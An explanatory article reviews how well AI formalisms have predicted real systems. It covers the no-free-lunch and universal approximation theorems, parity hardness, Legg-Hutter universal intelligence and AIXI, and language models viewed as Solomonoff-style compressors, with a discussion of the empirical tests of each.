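# The track record of mathematical formalisms in predicting the behavior of real AI systems

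## What would it mean for a formalism to predict an AI system?

In AI theory, a formalism is a set of mathematical definitions, with the theorems or calculations that follow from them, that researchers propose as a description of learning or agency. Some formalisms describe an ideal agent, including how it would choose, what intermediate goals it would pursue, and how its intelligence might be scored. Others describe how machines learn from data, and a few describe the pace of AI progress. Several are decades older than the systems people now apply them to. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) trace the tradition back to the artificial neurons of the mid-twentieth century. They argue that a real theory is on its way, but concede that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. How much these formalisms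 have predicted about real AI systems is an open question, and the answer differs a good deal from one to the next.

### Networks, losses and rewards

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image or an encoding of a sentence, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each label or each possible next word. It computes the output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and constants are the adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

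Training means finding good values for $\theta$. It needs a dataset, a loss $L(\theta)$, which is a single number measuring how wrong the outputs are, and a rule for changing the parameters. The usual rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step multiplies the gradient by a small number $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the parameters, which moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times. As Simon and colleagues point out, an experimenter can record every parameter, gradient and loss value. But prediction is still hard because so many parts interact and the data is messy.

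In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and a reward function scores what happens, without anyone supplying the correct outputs. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) presents in its usual form. At each time step, the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The probability of that reward and new state, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, so a large later reward can outweigh small immediate ones.

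Language models can fit the definition of a Markov decision process closely. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) treats a model doing addition as a process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or fragment of one), and the reward is 1 if the final sum is correct and 0 otherwise. The model is the policy. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) uses the same framework for models that reason at length, with the conditions that reward comes only at the final state, transitions are deterministic, and the agent can observe the full state. All three conditions hold for a model writing out a sum. The last two fail when the same model works on an office computer where other people change files it cannot see. A theorem that depends on those conditions is still true, but it doesn't apply to the model in that setting.

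### A theorem about every learner

Every theorem has this conditional form, and the no-free-lunch theorem is probably the best-known case of people forgetting it. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms by their expected error on examples outside the training data. He proved that for any two algorithms there are, loosely, as many targets (true rules linking inputs to labels) on which the first has the lower error as on which the second does.

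*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds and all six were tasty. Four possibilities remain for the other two, and the table shows the share of those two that each of three learners gets wrong.

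| Truth about the two untried bowls | Guesses tasty, tasty | Guesses not, not | Guesses tasty, not |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty, tasty | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| tasty, not | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| not, tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| not, not | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The learner in the first column extrapolates from experience, and the one in the second predicts the opposite of what experience suggests, yet they tie. They would still tie with different labels on the first six bowls, or with any finite number of bowls, as long as some remain untried. The same result applies to methods for choosing between algorithms. Averaged over all targets, cross-validation, which holds back part of the data and picks whichever algorithm does best on it, ties with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst.

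The problem with averaging over the four rows equally is that it amounts to tossing a fair coin for each untried bowl, so any number of tastings would carry no information about the next one. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes this objection, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat the uniform average as in effect assuming that learning is impossible. They also quote Wolpert's disclaimer that he was not asserting "that all algorithms are equivalent in practice, in the real world". In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving other results.

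Natural data have much more structure than coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured this structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. At most about one in 500 bit strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, so a uniform draw is almost always incompressible. They used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and many tabular datasets, and most shrank far below the size that random labels would need. They also found that networks are biased toward simple patterns by construction. Networks designed for images generalized on airline-delay and click-prediction tables rearranged into images, and language models with random, untrained parameters were already biased toward simpler number sequences.

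People used the no-free-lunch theorem to forecast that each kind of problem would need its own specially built learner. Instead, hand-designed methods for vision and language gave way to one architecture, the transformer, which now handles both. The forecast was wrong, but the theorem implied it only with the extra premise that real problems resemble a uniform draw from all possible problems.

Wolpert replies that showing real problems are not uniform does not show that any particular algorithm suits them, because performance depends on the match between the algorithm and the problems it meets. That seems right, so experiments on the networks' own bias matter as much as those on the data. The theorem survives only as a weaker claim, defended by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, that no learner working from data alone does well in every situation where some learner does. Every learner has a bias,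 and it takes experiments to find out which bias a neural network has and whether it fits the world.

### A theorem about what networks can represent

The universal approximation theorem errs, if anything, on the side of encouragement. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, considered networks with a single hidden layer, which compute

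$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, G(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $G$ is a "squashing function" that climbs from 0 to 1. They proved that with enough hidden units $q$, such a sum comes as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. The intuition, for a single input, is that a steep squashing function is nearly a step, one step minus another makes a bump, and enough bumps can trace any curve.

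Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in practice, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a fixed relation between input and output. They left open how many units a given accuracy takes. They also wrote that their theorem showed the early successes of neural networks were no fluke. That is a stretch, because by their own account Fourier series (sums of waves) have comparable approximating power, so this power cannot explain why networks in particular did so well. Inadequate learning is also a very broad category. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the theorem is an existence result with no bearing on whether gradient-based training will find the right parameters.

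Training sometimes fails to find weights that compute a function, even when the network can represent it. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a secret subset of the $d$ input bits and labeled each input by the subset's parity, meaning whether it contained an odd or even number of ones. Their network had one hidden layer of $10d$ units, provably enough to represent every such parity. As $d$ grew, accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

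Their explanation is a short theorem. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of uncorrelated targets, the amount by which the gradient varies from one target to another is at most

$$\frac{G(\mathbf{w})^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

where $G(\mathbf{w})$ here bounds how sharply the network's output responds to its parameters $\mathbf{w}$, and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of targets. There are $2^d$ parities, more than a billion at $d = 30$. So the downhill direction is practically the same whichever subset is the secret one, and following it reveals almost nothing. A deeper or wider network does not get around this.

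The same obstacle arises with newer architectures. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on parity with only the final answer as a target reached an accuracy of 0.66 on inputs of length 8 and 0.50, which is chance, on longer ones. Transformers that learned to write out intermediate steps scored 1.000 at every length from 8 to 256. Models that wrote no steps but had running targets during training solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, which can learn a hidden parity from worked steps and then, as training gradually removes the steps, come to output the answer directly. The network could represent the function throughout, but whether it learned the function depended on the training signal.

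### What counts as a prediction

Universal approximation theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, so failed training runs cannot refute them. Worst-case bounds are similarly hard to refute. If a theorem guarantees an error of at most 40% and a network makes errors 2% of the time, the theorem is correct but gives an engineer very little information. This is one reason Simon and colleagues favor accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Definitions are even further from being predictions. The Markov decision process is neither true nor false, only more or less suitable for a given system. Predicting behavior from any of these formalisms requires additional premises about real systems, and if the prediction fails, those premises may be wrong.

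An advance prediction is a claim about what a system will do, derived from a formalism before anyone has observed the result. An after-the-fact explanation derives a result that people already knew. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether the order matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) surveys the dispute. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". In a later thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same theory and the same data, but almost everyone trusts the second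 person more, because so many correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

Colin Howson gives the best counterexample to the view that data can't support a hypothesis built to fit them. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and uses the draws to estimate the share of black tickets. The estimate is chosen only to fit the draws, and the draws support it very well. But the urn has one unknown number and a sampling process that everybody understands. A theorist explaining a neural network can choose which simplification to make, which quantity to measure and which networks to measure it on. That much freedom makes it easy to fit known results well, so whether the explanation came before the results matters more than it does for urns.

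Four questions help in judging how much credit a formalism deserves for a result.

1. Did anyone state the claim before the result? Strict dates can mislead. Astronomers knew about the odd orbit of Mercury before general relativity, but Einstein did not use it in building the theory, so many philosophers count it as a success of nearly the same kind.
2. Was the claim quantitative? "Bigger networks will do better" is hard to get wrong. A number, or a rate, can miss.
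3. Would a rival view have led to a different forecast? Alan Musgrave's test for a novel prediction is that it should not also follow from the best competing theory. Mercury's orbit passes, because Newtonian mechanics did not straightforwardly yield it.
4. Did the assumptions hold in the system that researchers tested?

The hardness of parity does well on these questions. Theorists knew before 2017 that algorithms that see the data only through estimated averages cannot learn parities efficiently, and gradient descent is close to being such an algorithm. The bound shrinks exponentially with $d$, though it does not give 30 bits as the point where training stalls. Anyone who assumed that universal approximation implies learnability would have expected the network to succeed. The experiment met the theorem's conditions, and training worked when later researchers changed those conditions by supplying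 intermediate targets. The success is narrow, since few natural tasks resemble a secret random parity. The no-free-lunch theorem, taken as a forecast about natural data, fails the fourth question.

### Four meanings of "convergence"

The word "converge" causes confusion in this literature because it has several meanings. Predictions converge to the truth when a forecaster's probabilities approach the real ones as data accumulate. Training converges when the parameters settle near a local minimum of the loss, a point where the loss is lower than at any point close by, and further steps change little. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Representations converge when separately trained networks come to encode their inputs in similar ways.

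Evidence for one kind of convergence is not evidence for another. Training on 30-bit parity can converge while the network's answers remain no better than chance. If a hundred networks represented color in the same way, that would be no reason to expect agents to have the same goals.

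## Have universal intelligence measures ranked real systems correctly?

The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible problem the same weight, so all learners get the same average score. A universal intelligence measure gives simpler problems more weight, so learners can score differently. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known measure in *Universal Intelligence* and meant it to apply to any agent, from a program that acts at random to a human being. Nobody has calculated the score of a real system, because the formula contains a quantity that no program can compute. Researchers have instead built tests that approximate the formula or borrow its central idea, with mixed results.

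### Complexity, prediction and AIXI

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that Goldblum and colleagues used to study data. For a string $x$ and a fixed reference computer $U$, with $\ell(p)$ as the length of a program $p$ in bits, it is

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity $K$ because a short program prints it. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string, since some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

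The reference computer must be universal, meaning that it can run any other computer's programs when given a suitable interpreter. Switching to a different universal computer therefore changes $K$ by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every string (the invariance theorem).

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction. Imagine feeding the reference computer bits from a tossed coin. A program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs come up more often. Solomonoff's prior for a string $x$ is the total probability of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

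$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The next symbol is then probably the one that leaves $M$ highest when added to the sequence. Legg and Hutter give the example of 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say 10 comes next, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The rule "add 2" takes a shorter program, so the prior favors 10.

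In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this idea from predictors to agents. His ideal agent, AIXI, assigns a prior weight of $2^{-K}$ to every environment that a program could simulate. It updates those weights as observations and rewards come in, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the mixture. AIXI is uncomputable because $K$ is. Even if $K$ were known, averaging over all possible futures would be infeasible.

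### The formula

Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition of intelligence, distilled from dozens of others, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

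A few agents can be ranked by argument alone. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has paid off after which observation, and usually picks the best one. It outranks an agent that acts at random, because many environments have some regularity that it can exploit. It also outranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which can only play chess. A learner that remembers two steps back ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. These rankings are sensible, but almost anyone would have given them without the formula. On the more interesting case of human beings, Legg and Hutter thought that people might not score much above some machine learning algorithms, and wrote that only experiments could settle the question.

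### Changing the reference computer

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and a maze with a complexity of 10 bits. The game's weight is $2^{-3} = 0.125$, and the maze's is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, so its score is $0.125 \times 0.9 + 0.001 \times 0.1$, or about 0.113. Agent B is mediocre at the game and perfect in the maze.

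| | Reward in the game | Reward in the maze | Score if the game has 3 bits and the maze 10 | Score if the game has 10 bits and the maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.076 | 0.126 |

A scores higher on the first computer. On another computer, which has a short built-in command for mazes and no convenient way to write the game, the two program lengths are swapped and B's score is nearly ten times A's, even though both agents behave exactly as before.

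The invariance theorem is not much help here. A seven-bit difference is negligible in the complexity of a million-bit string, but the weights are powers of two, so it changes a weight by a factor of 128. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the reference computer, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computers were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect can be as large as the scale itself. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then choose a reference computer on which this environment has a very short program,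 so that it starts with an enormous weight. AIXI with this prior does nothing, so it never gets any evidence about what departing from the policy would bring, and the weight on the punishing environment never falls. AIXI departs only if its expected reward from continuing drops below a small threshold $\varepsilon$.

An AIXI built on one computer can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a different computer defines the measure. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost the maximum for some choice of computer. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

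Solomonoff's prior does not have this problem when the task is pure prediction. For any deterministic sequence of bits that a program can generate, a predictor using the prior makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity in mistakes, and changing the computer adds only a constant. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so evidence eventually overwhelms a bad prior, but an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior keeps it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but results of this kind showed that in general it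 does not.

Leike and Hutter consider these computers unnatural, but found no satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Requiring a computer to have a short interpreter for an ordinary one does not exclude the dogmatic case, since ten extra bits are enough when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It also leaves open which computer counts as ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by letting universal computers simulate one another, with probabilities that depended on the lengths of their interpreters. He looked for a stable distribution over the computers, but none exists.

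Even with a reasonable reference computer, an agent's average performance over all computable environments may reveal little about its performance in the one we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a purpose-built driving system starts with knowledge of roads and AIXI does not. Hutter proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another, but Leike and Hutter later showed that, in the class of all computable environments, this is true of every policy, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

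### Two tests from 2011

How much this matters in practice depends on how the measure behaves with an ordinary reference computer and ordinary agents, which Legg and Veness (2011) tested in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Following Solomonoff's construction, they generated each program by picking random symbols until the program ended. Short programs come up more often this way, so there is no need to compute $K$, and an agent's average reward over the sampled programs estimates its universal intelligence.

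Their reference computer ran BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth they added for randomness. Each sampled program read the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle and ran the rest twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that acting at random scored zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs.

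After 100,000 cycles of interaction the agents, from lowest to highest, were:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a refinement of Q(0).
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
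6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. It held when the number of symbols and the layout of the tape changed, except that MC-AIXI, which learned slowly, ranked lower in shorter runs. The result shows that the formula can yield a working test and that a plain reference computer need not produce absurd rankings. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because several of these agents are improved versions of others on the list, so nearly any broad set of tasks should put them in about this order. Legg and Veness described their single reference computer as one data point.

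In a harder case from the same year, Insa Cabrera gave people and a Q-learning program the same test for a master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011). José Hernández-Orallo, who has worked on complexity-based tests since the 1990s, supervised the thesis. The player moved around a small network of cells, where two objects called Good and Evil followed a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards. The player had to figure out from the rewards how the environment worked. Twenty doctoral students, researchers and professors each did seven exercises, with three to nine cells and 350 moves in total, and the program did the same ones.

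On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Scores fell for both as the patterns grew more complex, so the test was measuring something. But Insa Cabrera did not believe the scores reflected the real difference in intelligence, and concluded that a test can work for humans and machines separately without measuring both on the same scale. He suspected that the problem was the universal distribution, which favors simple environments so heavily that it almost never generates one that rewards social behavior or the reuse of earlier knowledge, both areas where people have an advantage.

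Other explanations are less damaging to the measure. Most participants said they had not understood the exercises until about halfway through, while Insa Cabrera had tuned the program's settings by trying 400 combinations. Legg and Veness objected that the environments in these tests no longer came from a universal computer. They suspected that the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

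So the result can't refute the formula, and Legg and Hutter had allowed for something like it anyway. But tabular Q-learning could not hold a conversation, repair a bicycle or learn a trade from a book. If it really matched a professor in universal intelligence, then universal intelligence was a poor guide to what a system could do in the world.

### What became of AIXI approximations

MC-AIXI (in full, MC-AIXI-CTW) was the most serious attempt to build something like AIXI. Joel Veness, Hutter, David Silver and colleagues published it in 2010 and 2011. It replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over models that predict the next symbol from a limited stretch of recent history, and it samples possible futures instead of considering all of them. In Legg and Veness's tests, more sampling steadily raised its score. Using a longer history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight,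 although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

MC-AIXI did not lead to capable systems. In 2015 Veness and Silver co-wrote a paper on the deep Q-network, which combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Today's leading systems are also large neural networks. The 2011 test ranked MC-AIXI above Q-learning, which was probably right for the programs tested, but it did not indicate that Q-learning would go further once a neural network replaced its table.

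### Tests of language models

Researchers have revived complexity-based tests for language models. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models had to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence of numbers, which amounts to finding an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. On sequences taken from audio, text and human DNA, Llama-3.1-405B wrote a program with the wrong output 78% of the time and GPT-4o did so 40% of the time. Both are 2024 models, so these figures are out of date. A more lasting finding is that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on artificial sequences, beat the much larger general models on sequences of that kind but struggled on real data. As with chess, a good score on a complexity test can come from narrow training.

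*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) is the more ambitious test. It updates Hernández-Orallo's 1998 C-test, in which test-takers give the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j. The C-test measured difficulty by Levin's complexity $Kt$, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike $K$, is computable. Even so, according to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs.

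In the new version the reference computer is itself a language model, and a program is a phrase in English. For the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, a suitable program is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The length of a phrase is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's own probabilities:

$$c(s \mid t) = -\sum_i \log_2 P(s_i \mid t, s_1 \dots s_{i-1})$$

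Here $t$ is the part of the series already shown and $s$ is the phrase, so wording that is more probable under the model in that context scores lower. An item's difficulty is the score of the lowest-scoring phrase found that makes the model continue the series correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses. Hernández-Orallo also rejects ambiguous items, such as the series a, b, b, c, c, for which one rule gives c as the next letter and another of similar length gives d.

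With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 of 151 generated items passed every check. Twelve language models then tried to supply the next five terms of each. The correlation between difficulty in bits and success was −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is a quantitative success, since difficulty was calculated without using the twelve models' answers. It is less clear how much of the success is due to the theory. Measuring difficulty only by the number of bits needed to encode the visible terms, without searching for a rule, already gives −0.68. Leaving running time out of the full measure gives −0.78, so Levin's addition of it contributed almost nothing here.

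The reference-computer problem remains, in a milder form. Hernández-Orallo fits a curve to each model's results and reports where its success rate falls to two thirds and to one third. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches those points at 69 and 105 bits, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 59 and 94. With Phi-4 as the reference, Haiku reaches them at 59 and 97 bits and Gemini at 71 and 125, so the order reverses, as it did for agents A and B. Chance may account for some of this, since the two sets of items are small and not identical. The broad order of strong and weak models is the same under both references. Legg and Veness suggested in 2011 that anyone using a complicated reference computer should pick one that resembles the real world. A language model is perhaps the closest available, though Hernández-Orallo notes that it brings a bias toward English and Western culture.

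His test also differs from Legg and Hutter's formula in two ways. It has no actions or exploration, a lack that was their main criticism of the original C-test. It also measures the complexity of the solution, while the formula uses the complexity of the environment. A complex environment can have a trivially simple solution. Legg and Hutter describe one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The 2026 results therefore support program length as a measure of how hard a puzzle is, but they do not test $\Upsilon$.

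The usual measures of AI capability don't use Kolmogorov complexity. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses statistical methods from human testing to infer the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together from the models' scores. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions written by experts. The ARC puzzles began with ideas from algorithmic information theory, but Hernández-Orallo observes that the test itself doesn't use the formalism, since its items are mostly hand-made and their difficulty is based on human performance. He argues that such benchmarks soon saturate, and that statistical methods can't assign a difficulty to a question that nothing has yet solved. His theoretical ability scale roughly agrees with Epoch's, with a correlation of 0.76 across the ten models that appear in both.

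### A definition rather than a test

Legg and Hutter answer most of this record by saying that they were offering a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random, roughly, if no program can significantly compress its opening stretches. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians run a limited set of tests. But defining randomness as passing those tests would be a mistake, because someone could then construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, defining intelligence as success on a fixed list of tasks would encourage people to build systems just for those tasks.

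This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, and the history of saturated benchmarks makes it look better than it did in 2007, but it does not answer Leike and Hutter's objection. An infinite sequence that is random relative to one universal computer is random relative to all of them, because the constant in the invariance theorem makes no difference over an infinite length. An agent's universal intelligence, however, depends on the reference computer, and choosing one means deciding which environments matter most. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid that kind of decision, which they saw as the source of cultural bias in human intelligence tests. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", but only relative to a chosen computer.

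## Do language models behave like ideal Bayesian predictors?

Solomonoff's predictor mostly avoids AIXI's problem with reference computers, and language models are also predictors. If training pushes them toward Solomonoff's ideal, they should be capable in many areas and learn from new examples according to the rules of probability. The prediction about capability has held up better than the one about learning.

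### Why prediction is compression

Any predictor can be used to compress files. A method called arithmetic coding uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a symbol with predicted probability $p$, so expected symbols take fewer bits than surprising ones.

Suppose the text is "sun", and a model gives "s" a probability of 1/4, then "u" 1/2, then "n" 1/2. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. In this example, "s" gets the slice from 0.25 to 0.5. Within it, "u" gets the upper half, from 0.375 to 0.5, and within that, "n" gets the lower half, from 0.375 to 0.4375. The numbers in this last slice are exactly those whose binary expansion begins 0.0110, so the four bits 0110 encode the word, with "s" taking two bits and the other letters one each. A decoder with the same model retraces the slices to recover the text. A predictor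 that gave each of 32 characters equal probability would need 5 bits per letter, or 15 in total.

Hernández-Orallo's test measured the length of a phrase by adding up the bits needed to encode each successive symbol. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) points out that developers minimize the same total when they train a language model to predict text. Compressors can also be used as predictors, by treating a continuation as more probable if it adds fewer bits to the compressed file.

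### What the theory implied in advance

Solomonoff proved that if a computable source $\mu$ generates the data, even with some randomness, his predictor's total expected squared error is at most $K(\mu) \ln 2$, however long the sequence runs. Human text contains sums, chess games and computer code, and predicting the last line of a sum requires some way of adding. An extremely good predictor of varied text would therefore look generally capable.

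Researchers linked compression with intelligence well before there were language models to test the link on. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites papers from 1998 and 1999, and in 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing a fixed portion of Wikipedia. The link was therefore predicted in advance, and the prediction was not trivial, since many people expected next-word prediction to produce only fluent imitation. But it was very loose. In 2006 it gave as much reason to improve file compressors as to build language models. It did not mention transformers or gradient descent, and it gave no estimate of how much text or computation would be enough.

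The theorem also concerns an uncomputable predictor, so it takes a further argument to connect it to trained networks. The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) sets one out. If training sequences come from many different tasks, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the Bayesian mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability of the sequence $x$ under one task and $w_\nu$ is that task's share of the training data. As a sequence unfolds, the mixture shifts weight toward the tasks that fit it. A network that matched the mixture would adapt to a new task from the text in front of it, with no change to its parameters.

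Real training stops short of the lowest possible loss, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much error this can add. If a network's expected loss over a whole sequence is $\eta$ bits above the ideal, its total squared error, averaged over tasks, is at most about $0.7\eta$ above the ideal. On a single task with weight $w$, though, the extra error can be on the order of $\eta/w$. With a gap of 0.01 bits, the average extra error is under 0.01, but on a task with a weight of $2^{-20}$ it could be around 10,000.

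In their proof, Li and Teng pick an opening so rare that training data almost never contain it, and replace the predictions that follow it with coin tosses. The average loss barely changes, but the model does badly on a task that always begins with this opening. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and still fail on unusual tasks. They offer this explanation after the fact, and the theorem shows only that such failures are possible. The theorem does suggest giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data, which developers already do.

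### Testing language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues used language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grayscale image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla 70B, which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
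| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its parameters | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

The paper's abstract reports even better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. On either set of figures, a text model beat formats designed for images and sound. The theory implied this kind of generality, but training on prediction did not produce it by itself, since the small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) later trained small models on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image and audio data. These models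 could handle several kinds of data at once, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not been trained on.

The last row of the table is awkward for the theory. Solomonoff's prior favors short programs, and Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. If the parameters count toward the compressed file, the small transformer compresses Wikipedia far better, to 17.7% of its original size. One could reasonably reply that a short training script can regenerate the parameters as the data arrive, so only the script should count. Delétang and colleagues note that this accounting favors large networks, but they didn't use it because training during compression takes so much computation. Still, the theory leaves open whether the largest models are simple or enormously complex, so it could not have given anyone a reason to build them.

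Huang and colleagues tested whether language models that compress text better also perform better on tasks. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points.

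The fit was much weaker when the text did not match the skill being tested, for example when Huang and colleagues used web pages to predict mathematics scores. Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than the fitted line predicted. Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had been trained on benchmark questions, and excluded them from that fit.

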